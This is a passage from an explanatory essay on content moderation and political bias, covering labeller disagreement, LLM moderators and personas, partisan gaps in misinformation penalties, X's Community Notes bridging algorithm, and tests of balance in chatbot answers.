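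People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, which measures denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities, rated the prejudiced posts as less racist (a correlation of −0.57, which is strong for a study of this kind). People who thought hate speech does serious harm rated the same posts as more racist (a correlation of 0.53). Conservatives rated these posts as less racist than liberals did, but conservatives and people with traditional values found the swearing more offensive. A moderator trained on the ratings of a more conservative pool of labellers might therefore remove more swearing and less racial prejudice, so a company can't describe a pool as simply strict or lenient.

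The results for posts in African American English were weaker. In the first study, conservatism and racist beliefs correlated below 0.1 with rating these posts as racist, and Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found them. In a second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, conservatives were clearly more likely to rate posts in the dialect as racist.

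Sap and colleagues also compared people's ratings with scores from Perspective API, a Google tool that many websites have used to detect toxic comments. For posts prejudiced against Black people, the tool's scores correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. Both correlations are weak and the difference between them narrowly missed statistical significance, so this is only a hint that the tool had learned one group's view. Participants gave their personal impressions, whereas companies often give labellers detailed definitions, which may reduce the influence of the labellers' beliefs.

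### Choosing a jury

If the mix of labellers affects the result, a company could choose that mix openly. Gordon and colleagues proposed a way to do this without hiring new labellers for every platform. Their system learns to predict how each labeller in a dataset would rate a new comment. The person in charge then specifies a jury, for example six men and six women, divided evenly among four racial groups. The software draws labellers who fit the description, predicts their ratings, repeats the draw many times, and reports a typical verdict and how the jurors split.

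The system can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision. In the example of groups A and B, a jury with six members from each group would be expected to vote 55 per cent to 45 to remove the comment. Replacing two A jurors with B jurors would lower the expected share for removal to about 47 per cent, and the comment would stay.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for toxic comments. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as juries drawn from the dataset's ordinary pool would have had. Using the moderators' juries changed the verdict on 14 per cent of comments. The moderators evidently wanted a different mix of people from the pool their classifiers would otherwise have used, but the experiment could not show that their choices were better.

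The members of such a jury never see the comment, so the jury represents people only as well as the software predicts their judgements. Whoever chooses the members also has the power that the recruiter used to have by accident. Gordon and colleagues defend their system as progress "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor", but the owner of a racist forum could use it to choose a jury that finds nothing objectionable. The advantage is that outsiders could ask to see the list of seats.

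### Language models without a definition

A language model can moderate without labels made for moderation. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method in which the company gives the model an instruction, a policy and a post. The model estimates the probability that the post violates the policy, and the company acts if the probability is above a threshold.

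In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested what seven systems treat as hateful with no policy defining hate speech. The systems included moderation tools from OpenAI and the French company Mistral, general models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Perspective API. The researchers combined 125 groups of people with stock phrases to make more than 1.3 million sentences, most of them hateful and the rest positive or neutral.

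The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation tool. For the same sentences about "woke people", OpenAI's moderation tool averaged 0.42 and Mistral's averaged 0.94. For sentences about Christians, the averages ranged from 0.59 to 0.97. Taken together, the systems gave higher scores to attacks based on race or sexual orientation than to attacks based on education or class.

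These gaps exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because the scores don't mean the same thing in every system. OpenAI's tool appeared to flag a sentence at about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63, so a score of 0.5 would lead to removal under OpenAI's tool but not Mistral's. But different scales can't explain the scores Fasching and Lelkes got when they put slurs into friendly sentences, such as "All [slur] are great people." For slurs against Black people, Claude's average scores were between 0.86 and 1.00, while those of OpenAI's tool were between 0.02 and 0.14. Mistral's tool gave scores above 0.99 to positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan, which OpenAI's tool scored at 0.03. The systems apparently differed in whether a hateful word or group was enough for a sentence to be scored as hateful, regardless of what the sentence said about it.

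A platform that chose between these tools on price would also have chosen a standard for what counts as hate. Companies have since replaced most of these models, however, and real posts are more varied than template sentences.

### Whether a written policy settles the verdict

A policy should reduce such differences by giving every model the same standard to apply. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, using newer models and 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. They gave the models either short descriptions of Bluesky's categories, such as "rude" or "intolerance", or a fuller policy of about 3,000 words (Meta's has about 26,000) with reasons, detailed rules and exceptions. The fuller policy roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and brought their decisions closer to human reviewers'.

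Models given the full policy mostly agreed with one another. On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, two of them, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, had an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. When they disagreed, they tended to cite different parts of the policy. If Gemma labelled a post rude and Qwen labelled it safe, Gemma usually cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen cited the exceptions. In another disagreement, Gemma treated a crude insult to Christ and the reader as intolerance towards Christians, while Qwen treated it as bad language.

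Two of the researchers then judged independently which model had made the better decision in each dispute. Their agreement score was only 0.27, and in the disputes over rudeness they preferred the same decision 40 per cent of the time. They were not professional moderators, who might have agreed more. But the result suggests that the policy had resolved most of the easy cases and that the remaining disputes were ones that also divide people.

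#### Definitions that change verdicts without improving them

Hate speech has no single definition. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) uses four datasets with different definitions. One excludes attacks on people solely for being male, white or heterosexual, while another covers hostility based on any innate characteristic. A post that insults men for being men could therefore count as hateful under the second definition but not the first. Conventional classifiers trained on one dataset scored up to 54 points lower on a 100-point measure of accuracy when tested on another.

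Giving a model the right definition changed up to 28 per cent of its verdicts, but it significantly improved agreement with the human labels in only 29 per cent of comparisons and reduced it in just as many. The models may have misapplied the definitions, or the labellers may never have followed them closely, in which case a model that did would get a lower score for following them. Agreement with the labels can't distinguish between these explanations.

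Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) provide evidence in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* that models are partly at fault. They told four models, including GPT-5.2, to judge posts by one criterion at a time: offensive wording, harmful intent, or practical help in causing harm. A post saying that a group deserves a beating expresses harmful intent but gives no instructions, so the last two criteria should produce different verdicts. In cases like this, the models often gave the same verdict under both. They seemed to judge whether a post was bad in general, whichever criterion they were given. The size of the problem is uncertain because the answers treated as correct were based on another AI model's scores. For practical help, those answers matched an existing set of human labels only 70 per cent of the time.

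Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves as a sign of friendship or pride, are difficult for any policy to handle. According to *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), the moderation model WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of three slurs as harmful. OpenAI's moderation tool gave many reclaimed uses high scores for hate or harassment, but scored many insulting uses of one of the slurs near zero. Adding a sentence to the policy that permits reclaimed slurs might help, but the model would still have to infer from a few words who was speaking to whom.

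#### Labellers return

In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, Badhe and Tiwari (2026) propose handling the cases that a policy leaves open by adding a short "playbook" of extra rules to the official policy, which stays unchanged. An AI model writes the playbook after studying mistakes made under the policy on 240 to 480 labelled examples. In each section of the policy, the moderating model checks for exceptions, such as a quotation or a friendly use of a slur, before it looks for violations. The method also tracks which earlier errors each rule corrects and which correct decisions it reverses.

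Across three datasets, the playbooks raised a 100-point measure of accuracy by 4 to 11 points. They also cut the models' rate of wrongly flagging posts about protected groups by up to 24 percentage points. The rules are easy to read, which is an improvement on a classifier whose standards nobody wrote down. But a "mistake" here means a departure from the human labels, and one of the datasets was HateXplain, where the labellers disagreed on half the posts. The rules therefore reflect the labellers' judgement, even though they look like the company's own.

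### Giving the moderator a political identity

A company could also change a model's verdicts by giving it a persona. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) gave models short descriptions of invented people and had the models answer a political questionnaire as those people. For each model, they picked 400 personas with extreme positions and had the model judge hateful content using those personas.

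Personas hardly changed overall accuracy. For one model, Qwen 2.5, it was 80.8 per cent without a persona and 81.3 per cent with one. But personas made a large difference when Civelli and colleagues tested 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups, all of which human labellers had called hateful. An engineer who checked only overall accuracy would miss this. The table shows how often two sizes of Meta's Llama model recognised the attacks.

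| Target of the attack | Smaller model, left-wing persona | Smaller model, right-wing persona | Larger model, left-wing persona | Larger model, right-wing persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wingers | 60.5% | 42.0% | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| Right-wingers | 56.6% | 42.5% | 63.1% | 75.9% |

In the smaller model, left-wing personas flagged more attacks on both sides. In the larger one, each persona was more likely to flag attacks on its own side. Qwen, which is between them in size, showed the same pattern as the larger model. Larger models may be better at adopting a persona, though three models are too few to establish a trend.

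An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection* (2025), found no correlation between a persona's politics and the labels the model gave. It tested a single model on hateful memes, few of which were probably about party politics. The two results are compatible if political personas matter mainly when the content is political. Non-political personas can matter too, since *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) found that hate speech labels varied with both the personality type assigned and the model used.

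Changing a model's persona takes one sentence, whereas changing a pool of labellers means hiring people and collecting their labels again. Few platforms would tell a model to moderate as an extreme partisan, but they might add an innocent-looking description such as "you are a concerned parent". A company that does this should check whose posts the model then removes, as well as how accurate its decisions are.

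### Mistaken labellers and different standards

Some labellers are careless, tired or ignorant, so a company that treated every label as a sincere moral view would build a bad classifier. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses examples to separate several causes of disagreement. Two people may both understand "You're being ridiculous" and consistently disagree about whether it is offensive. They may also agree that sarcasm is offensive, while one of them keeps failing to notice it in "Whatever you say, boss" and so mislabels it by her own standard. "Oh, that's just perfect" is so ambiguous without context that the same person might label it differently on different days.

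The share of disagreement that comes from error depends on the task. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites research that attributed fewer than a quarter of the disagreements in two datasets of people's preferences between chatbot answers to pure error. Muhumuza and colleagues found something similar for hate speech in HateXplain, where labellers had marked the words that justified their choice. When two people disagreed over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, 58 per cent of the pairs had marked largely the same words, and some had marked exactly the same ones. Carelessness doesn't explain that pattern well, although with three labellers per post nobody can rule it out in a particular case.

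*NUTMEG* (2025) presents a method that gives less weight to labellers who seem unreliable, but allows for systematic differences between groups when judging reliability. This preserves a minority's view better than a simple majority vote does, but it can't distinguish a group's shared values from its shared mistakes. For example, if most labellers in a pool don't know that a word is friendly in African American English, they will consistently mislabel it.

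Experts can correct mistakes like that one. A speaker of the dialect knows what the word means, and an experienced moderator may recognise a coded insult that a newcomer misses. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied five years of records from 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial, and found some support for relying on experience. About one in seven moderation actions belonged to a case with conflicting decisions, and almost half of those actions were in cases involving a bot. Bots mostly removed comments, and people often restored them. When one human moderator reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had served 51 days longer on average.

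Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. That may be partly right, but 51 days is a small difference among people who may serve for years. Senior moderators may also prevail because they have more authority. Experts also disagree with one another. Gordon and colleagues mention a study in which three professional fact-checkers all agreed on only half the web pages they assessed, even though whether a page is false should be easier to settle than whether a joke is offensive.

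Expertise helps people describe a comment accurately, but calling it "offensive", like calling it "callous", also expresses a judgement. In the example with groups A and B, suppose that many members of B keep the comment because they don't recognise a piece of slang as a threat. Once somebody explains the slang, the share of B who call the comment hateful might rise from 30 to 60 per cent. Both pools would then remove it, by majorities of 64 and 70 per cent. But if the members of B already understood the slang and think people should put up with such remarks, the explanation will change nothing, and the company will still have to choose between a pool that keeps the comment and a pool that removes it.

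## Unequal penalties under the same misinformation rule

Even if everyone accepted a company's choice of judges, the same rule could penalise one political side far more than the other. This can happen because of bias, or because one side breaks the rule more often. People on the side penalised more often take the disparity as evidence of bias. Reason, an American libertarian magazine, reported in 2024 that JD Vance blamed such disparities on political bias.

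Suppose a platform penalises accounts that share false claims. Two parties have 1,000 accounts each, and 10 per cent of Party A's accounts and 5 per cent of Party B's share such claims. The platform catches 80 per cent of the offenders in each party and wrongly penalises 2 per cent of the other accounts.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that share false claims | 100 | 50 |
| Offenders caught | 80 | 40 |
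| Innocent accounts | 900 | 950 |
| Innocent accounts penalised | 18 | 19 |
| Total penalised | 98 | 59 |

The platform treats the parties neutrally, but the effect is unequal because it penalises 39 more accounts from Party A than from Party B. To equalise the totals, it could penalise 39 more accounts from Party B, but catching every offender there would add only ten. If all 39 were innocent, the number of innocent Party B accounts penalised would rise from 19 to 58, or from 2 to about 6 per cent of the party's innocent accounts. The platform could instead let off 39 of Party A's offenders, but it would then penalise only 41 per cent of Party A's offenders, compared with 80 per cent of Party B's.

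Party B also has grounds for complaint under the original rule, because about 32 per cent of its penalised accounts are innocent (19 of 59), compared with 18 per cent of Party A's (18 of 98). The platform penalises innocent accounts at the same rate in both parties, but Party B has fewer offenders, so mistakes make up a larger share of its penalties.

The totals alone can't show whether the platform is biased. Suppose only 50 accounts in each party shared false claims, and the platform penalised 6 per cent of Party A's innocent accounts but 2 per cent of Party B's. It would again penalise about 98 accounts in Party A and 59 in Party B. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to measure what accounts in each party posted.

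### Suspensions after the 2020 election

*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study that Mosleh and four colleagues published in *Nature*. They sampled 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the 2020 US presidential election, half of whom had shared a hashtag supporting Donald Trump and half a hashtag supporting Joe Biden. The researchers recorded which news sites each person linked to in the month before the election, then checked nine months later whether Twitter had suspended the account. It had suspended 19.6 per cent of the Trump group and 4.5 per cent of the Biden group.

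Eight professional fact-checkers rated the trustworthiness of 60 news sites, some mainstream, some highly partisan and some fake. By their ratings, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites as the Biden group.

Mosleh and his colleagues concluded that the difference in suspensions is not evidence of bias, but did not claim to have ruled bias out. They could not see why Twitter suspended each account. In January 2021, for example, the company removed more than 70,000 accounts linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory, which may explain some of the gap. Sharing a link to an unreliable site is also different from sharing a false claim, since unreliable sites publish some true stories.

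The researchers found similar associations in seven other datasets, covering 2016 to 2023 and people from 16 countries. But politics predicts an individual's behaviour only weakly. *Partisan asymmetries in exposure to misinformation* (Rao, Morstatter and Lerman, 2022) reports a correlation of −0.2 between how conservative and how factual people's sources were in Twitter discussions of COVID-19. Hardliners on both sides tended to share material that was less factual than what they saw, while moderates tended to filter such material out. A platform that treated conservatism as a sign of dishonesty would therefore misjudge many people.

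A different rule might penalize liberals more than conservatives. Chang, Druckman and colleagues (2025), in *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, examined who retweeted nearly 1.3 million posts by members of Congress between 2009 and 2019. Google's Perspective API rated the posts liberals shared as more toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful, than those conservatives shared. If a platform demoted rude political posts, liberals might complain about unequal penalties. The study covered only politicians' posts, so it can't show which side is ruder overall.

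### Whether the judges of truth are biased

An obvious objection to this research is that its results depend on who decided which sites were unreliable. If most fact-checkers are liberal, they may distrust conservative sites more than those sites deserve. Their ratings would then overstate how much misinformation conservatives share, and a company that relied on similar judgements would suspend too many conservatives. The study would have compared biased suspensions with biased ratings.

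Mosleh and his colleagues therefore also collected ratings from groups with equal numbers of ordinary people from each political side. By these ratings too, the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality sites.

Averaging the scores of a group of raters balanced by party can cancel out opposite biases. If a site deserves a score of 3 out of 5, and one party's raters give it 4 while the other's give it 2, the average is right. Averaging doesn't correct a bias that both parties share. If both distrust sites they have never heard of, they will both give a careful but obscure site a low score. That would make conservatives look worse if they read more small outlets. This bias seems unlikely to explain a fourfold difference, especially since the professionals, who should be less dependent on familiarity, got much the same result.

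Both sets of raters judged whole sites, though, and most posts contain no link. X's Community Notes allows a closer test because its users judge individual posts and its software checks for agreement between people who usually disagree.

### How Community Notes chooses what to show

Twitter, now X, launched Community Notes in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Users who join can write a short note under a post they think is misleading. Other members rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. If the ratings are good enough, everyone on X can see the note.

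At first, Twitter showed a note if at least 84 per cent of its raters called it helpful. That rule works badly if people rate notes by party, because a large enough party can publish whatever notes it likes. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) describes how contributors tended to approve notes by people who shared their politics and reject notes by opponents.

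Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, present the replacement that they developed at Twitter. It uses bridging, which means rewarding content that people who usually disagree both rate well. The software tries to predict every rating with this formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The terms are as follows:

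- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is the leniency of this user compared with other raters.
- i_n is the helpfulness of this note after the model has allowed for everything else.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the user and the note, as positions on a line that runs through zero.

The model predicts a better rating when a user's and a note's viewpoint scores are on the same side of zero, because their product is positive, and a worse rating when they are on opposite sides. The software calculates these scores from the ratings alone.

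A simplified example shows what this changes. Suppose 90 people on the left, with a viewpoint of −1, and 10 on the right, with a viewpoint of +1, rate two notes. They are all equally lenient, and μ is 0.3. Everyone on the left finds the first note helpful and nobody on the right does. To match those ratings, the model needs

left: 0.3 + i_n − f_n = 1

right: 0.3 + i_n + f_n = 0

The solution is a helpfulness of 0.2 and a viewpoint of −0.5. Eighty per cent of each camp find the second note helpful, so its viewpoint is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.5. Twitter set the helpfulness threshold for showing a note at 0.40.

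| | First note | Second note |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who find it helpful | 90% | 80% |
| Helpfulness in the model | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Under the 84 per cent rule | Shown | Not shown |
| Under bridging | Not shown | Shown |

The model is also designed to give helpfulness scores cautiously. The software fits the formula by minimising its prediction errors plus a penalty for large values of each term. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so where either could explain the ratings, the model attributes them mostly to viewpoint. If only the 90 people on the left had rated the first note, its ratings would be 0.7 above the general tendency, and a close fit would attribute about 0.58 of this to viewpoint and only 0.12 to helpfulness. A note therefore can't reach the threshold through high ratings from one camp alone.

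Notes with a helpfulness of −0.08 or less are labelled "not helpful", and those between the two thresholds need more ratings. In the 2022 version, the software then removed raters if fewer than 66 per cent of their early ratings matched the provisional results, or if they had written too many poor notes. This removed about half of the raters, and the software repeated the whole calculation with the rest.

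Removing raters who usually disagree with the rest excludes careless and malicious people, but it can also exclude sincere dissenters. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* that new members must earn a rating score before they can write notes, which they do when their ratings match the eventual outcome. A member who wants to write notes therefore still has a reason to predict what others will accept instead of saying what she thinks.

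X has since added more models, including some for particular topics and groups of users, and a requirement that a note's viewpoint be within 0.5 of zero. According to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's decisions, X began testing a new way of combining scores in November 2025 after criticism that notes appeared too slowly. AI programs can now write notes, and DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six that dominate the programme. A note still needs approval from raters with different perspectives.

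Wojcik and colleagues tested the original version in surveys of Twitter users. People who saw a note that the algorithm had selected were about 26 per cent less likely to agree with the misleading post, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. Compared with simpler methods, bridging raised the notes' perceived helpfulness by about 3 percentage points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans. This narrowed the gap between the parties, but nearly 80 per cent of Democrats still found the notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans.

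### Notes on Democratic and Republican posts

If Republicans received more penalties only because fact-checkers were biased, the difference should disappear when flagging a post requires agreement between users with opposing views. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) tested this in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, using English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024. They used two methods to infer each poster's party from the accounts the poster followed. Where the methods disagreed or one gave no answer, they had a language model read the poster's posts.

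| | Posts by Democrats | Posts by Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 218,382 proposed notes | 40% | 60% |
| Proposed notes that became helpful | 6.8% | 10.4% |
| Number of helpful notes | 5,911 | 13,658 |

Republican posts received 2.3 times as many helpful notes as Democratic ones. The ratio fell to 1.7 when the researchers used only one of their two methods of inferring party, and to 2.1 when they used only the other. The imbalance was largest for health, where Republicans wrote 82 per cent of the posts with helpful notes, and smallest for the economy, where they wrote 64 per cent.

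Renault and colleagues considered two other explanations. In a random sample of posts containing the word "the", Democrats had written more than Republicans, even after Musk bought the company, which counts against the explanation that Republicans post more. The other explanation is that most contributors are Democrats who target their opponents. That could explain why people proposed 1.5 times as many notes on Republican posts as on Democratic ones. But bridging should then have reduced the imbalance, because notes that only Democrats liked would fail. Instead, the imbalance grew to 2.3 times among notes rated helpful.

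This is good evidence that bias alone doesn't produce the difference. It's less reliable as a measure of how much more misinformation Republicans share, for three reasons.

The comparison doesn't account for how many people saw each post. Wojcik and colleagues found that the number of views was the main predictor of whether a post received a note. Gauthier and colleagues showed that X's ranked feed gave conservative posts an advantage in the summer of 2023, so misleading Republican posts may have received more notes partly because more people saw them.

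The success rate depends on the quality of the proposed notes as well as the accuracy of the posts. Contributors proposed 1,011 notes on posts from Joe Biden's account, and only 13 reached helpful status. Many of the rest may have been political arguments about posts that contained no real error. If Republicans wrote more notes of that kind than Democrats, the success rate would be lower on Democratic posts even if both parties' posts were equally accurate.

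Finally, bridging requires agreement from some people on each side, but those people may not be typical of their side. Conservatives who volunteer to check facts on X could be unusually willing to criticise other conservatives. If liberal volunteers were more loyal to their side, corrections of Republicans would pass more easily than corrections of Democrats. Renault and colleagues' argument covers the number of contributors but not this possible difference in loyalty.

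Still, professional fact-checkers, balanced groups of laypeople and Community Notes have different weaknesses, yet all three flag more misinformation from Republicans. The most likely explanation is that Republicans on American social media did share more misinformation in these years. Musk and Zuckerberg therefore can't infer bias from unequal penalties alone. But fact-checkers could be biased even if one party shares more falsehoods. The results also don't settle what a platform should do about a false post, because Democrats and Republicans disagree about removal even when they agree that a claim is false.

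### False claims on which the camps never agree

Bridging measures agreement, and people can disagree even when the evidence is clear. Suppose 95 per cent of raters on the left call a correction of the stolen-election claim helpful, but only 32 per cent on the right do. The second figure is the share of Republicans who rejected that claim in Kozyreva and colleagues' survey. With the same simplified numbers as before, the correction's helpfulness is (0.95 + 0.32) / 2 − 0.3, or about 0.34, so X would not show it. However good its sources were, it would need 45 per cent of raters on the right to call it helpful to reach the threshold.

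Wojcik and colleagues foresaw this problem, warning that in an extreme case the system might choose notes well only on trivial topics. They had, however, seen it produce good notes on contentious ones. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) found that X published about 11 per cent of 2.3 million notes, but the rate varied greatly by topic.

| Topic of note | Share published |
|---|---|
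| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| Cryptocurrency | 22.2% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| COVID-19 and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Climate | 8.7% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

Some of the notes were rightly left unpublished, and people may write more bad notes about Gaza than about fraudulent giveaways. But Mohammadi and colleagues cite a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 74 per cent of accurate notes about the 2024 US election were never published.

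These rates can also treat parties unequally when their false claims are about different topics. Suppose people propose 100 notes on one party's false claims about elections and 50 on the other party's false claims about scams. At the rates in the table, X would publish about 7 notes on the first party's posts and 14 on the second's, so the first party would get half as many corrections despite making twice as many false claims. The rule also rewards loyalty, because raters can protect their own side by rejecting every correction of it. Renault and colleagues' ratio of 2.3 could therefore be too low as well as too high, depending on which party's raters are more likely to reject corrections of its false claims.

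#### The 2026 midterms

The midterm elections in November 2026 tested this system on both X and Meta's platforms. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports an analysis by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In the weeks before the vote, 93.1 per cent of the false election claims that NewsGuard examined on X had no visible note, and only 13 posts had one. The claims without notes included some that Musk had promoted. NewsGuard chose the claims and judged them false, so its analysis is open to the same dispute over biased judges. But bias could explain a figure that high only if NewsGuard was wrong about most of the claims.

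In 2025, Meta replaced professional fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, initially using X's published algorithm. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reviews how the notes worked in the first nationwide vote since the change. As the title indicates, contributors added notes to politicians' posts, but some of those notes were not fact checks.

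Coverage seems to be low on Meta's platforms too. In September 2026 Meta announced that more than 1.4 million contributors had produced over 50,000 notes. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calculates that this is about one note for every 28 contributors, and worries that people will stop writing notes that nobody sees. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram covered 3 per cent of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. The other notes may still have been useful, because volunteers choose different posts from professionals. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research showing that volunteers on X prefer to annotate posts by people with large followings.

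A missing note can mislead readers as well as leave them uninformed. Andreou and Sirivianos cite an experiment in which warnings on some false headlines made false headlines without warnings look more accurate. If notes appear on scams but not on election rumours, readers may conclude that the rumours have passed a check.

Notes that do appear are often late. According to research that Mohammadi and colleagues review, a note takes about 15 hours on average to appear, by which time the post has usually reached 80 per cent of its audience. Any system that waits for ratings has some delay, but bridging has to wait for ratings from both camps.

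#### More than one kind of disagreement

X's model places everyone along a single dimension. Andreou and Sirivianos fitted the same model to 213 million ratings and found that adding a second dimension clearly improved its predictions of unseen ratings, while a third added almost nothing. The main dimension corresponds roughly to left and right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news organisations, because notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine have the most extreme scores on it.

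A note might cite a health agency to correct a claim about vaccines. Raters on both the left and the right who trust the agency might like the note, while those who distrust it might not. X may not publish such a note, even though it hardly divides left from right. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5 per cent of those that also caused little disagreement on the second dimension and 11.7 per cent of those that caused the most.

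Adding the second dimension to the model wouldn't by itself get these notes published, because they scored low on helpfulness in both versions. X would also have to decide which disagreements a note must bridge. It would publish even fewer notes if it required agreement across both dimensions, and more if either were enough, including some that one political side rejected. Andreou and Sirivianos leave that choice open. As with choosing how many clusters to look for in a consultation, an engineer's setting determines whose disagreement counts.

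The main division also differs between countries. When Meta (2025) asked its Oversight Board which countries to leave out of Community Notes, it raised the possibility that people in some places might disagree more along ethnic lines than political ones, and that some countries might have too little disagreement for the algorithm to use. In small language communities, the problem may just be a shortage of raters. Andreou and Sirivianos found only 1,921 notes in Greek script, with a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 for all notes. After adjusting for the number of ratings, they found that X published Greek notes at about the usual rate.

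A small group of determined raters may also be able to block notes. In simulations described by Mohammadi and colleagues, a small fraction of biased or careless raters kept helpful notes from ever appearing. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, attribute part of the problem to the model giving every rater equal influence over a note's helpfulness, after allowing for ideology. They propose estimating each rater's quality as well. That could make the system faster and harder to manipulate, but it would still depend on the two camps agreeing.

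#### What to do when there is no agreement

Bridging is a reasonable way to choose a correction that people on both sides will trust, but a poor way to decide whether a claim needs correcting, because it is least likely to catch the most divisive falsehoods. A platform could rely on evidence to decide which claims need correcting and use bridging to choose the correction. For example, independent experts could decide that a rumour about polling stations was false, and users from both sides could then choose the clearest of several accurate notes. People who distrust the experts would object, but they would at least see an explanation that some people on their own side had approved.

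Meta already limits its reliance on agreement by removing misinformation that expert partners determine is likely to contribute directly to imminent violence or physical harm. For most other false claims, a note is the only response, and Meta neither demotes the post nor counts it against the user. A mistaken note therefore does less harm than a mistaken suspension. By the same reasoning that Rudner applied to drugs and belt buckles, Meta could accept a somewhat higher risk of error when publishing notes than when punishing people.

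### Using bridging to rank feeds

Some researchers want to use bridging to decide which posts people see, as well as which corrections. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes several such systems. One of them, "diverse approval", uses a model to predict how people from each of two parties would rate a post about public affairs. The lower of the two predictions is the post's bridging score, and a post counts as bridging if it scores at least 3. A post with predicted ratings of 5 and 2 therefore fails, while one with 3 and 4 passes. The system then replaces other posts about public affairs with bridging posts, and adds more bridging posts if they make up less than 15 per cent of the feed.

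The developers did not systematically validate the model that predicts these ratings. If it mispredicts what one party likes, the feed will choose bridging posts based on preferences that party doesn't have. Community Notes has an advantage here because it uses ratings from real people.

Requiring approval from both sides is a more serious problem for ranking than for corrections. A good note about a false claim should in principle persuade both sides, because there is a fact for them to agree on, but a post about what justice requires may divide people however well its author argues. In the United States of 1850, a feed that promoted only what both slaveholders and their opponents approved of would have hidden most arguments for abolition, though readers might have found it pleasantly calm.

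## What makes an AI answer on a contested issue balanced

A chatbot can please both sides without hiding divisive arguments, because a single answer can include opposing ones. Someone who wants to keep the death penalty may dislike every argument for abolishing it and still approve of an answer that sets out both cases. But people disagree about what counts as balanced. Researchers and companies have tested chatbots against at least four definitions, and an answer can meet one but not another.

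### Slant, mirrored requests and coverage

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall treated an answer as balanced if readers see no slant in it. In their 2025 study, which Hall describes in *AI's Political Architecture*, they asked the major models contentious questions, such as whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. A representative sample of Americans then rated how far each answer leaned left or right. On average, people saw a noticeable left-wing slant in every major model except Google's Gemini, and saw the most in Grok, which Elon Musk promotes as an alternative to "woke" AI. Republicans saw more slant than Democrats did, but even Democrats saw some in three of the five models. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated the answers that came out as unslanted much higher in quality.

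But an average of zero could mean either that nobody saw a slant or that half the readers saw a left-wing slant and the other half a right-wing one. Stray, Yang and colleagues also point out in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) that an answer can be free of slant but useless, such as a refusal.

Anthropic and OpenAI have published tests that give their own models requests leaning in opposite political directions. If a model writes a persuasive essay for abolishing the death penalty, it should write an equally good one for keeping it. Rating each essay's slant doesn't help here, because the user wants each essay to be one-sided. Hall considers the tests serious work but objects that the companies use their own models as judges. A model may fail to detect a bias that it shares, and he reports that AI ratings of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans.

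Outsiders can run mirrored tests too. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, asked six models to write about 107 Swedish policy proposals, once as good ideas and once as bad ones. The models argued against a proposal 97 to 99 per cent of the time when the request called it a bad idea, and for it 83 to 93 per cent of the time when the request called it a good one. The proposals came from both the left and the right, so this difference doesn't show a political lean, as it would if it appeared mainly on one party's proposals. A model could also pass a mirrored test by agreeing with every user.

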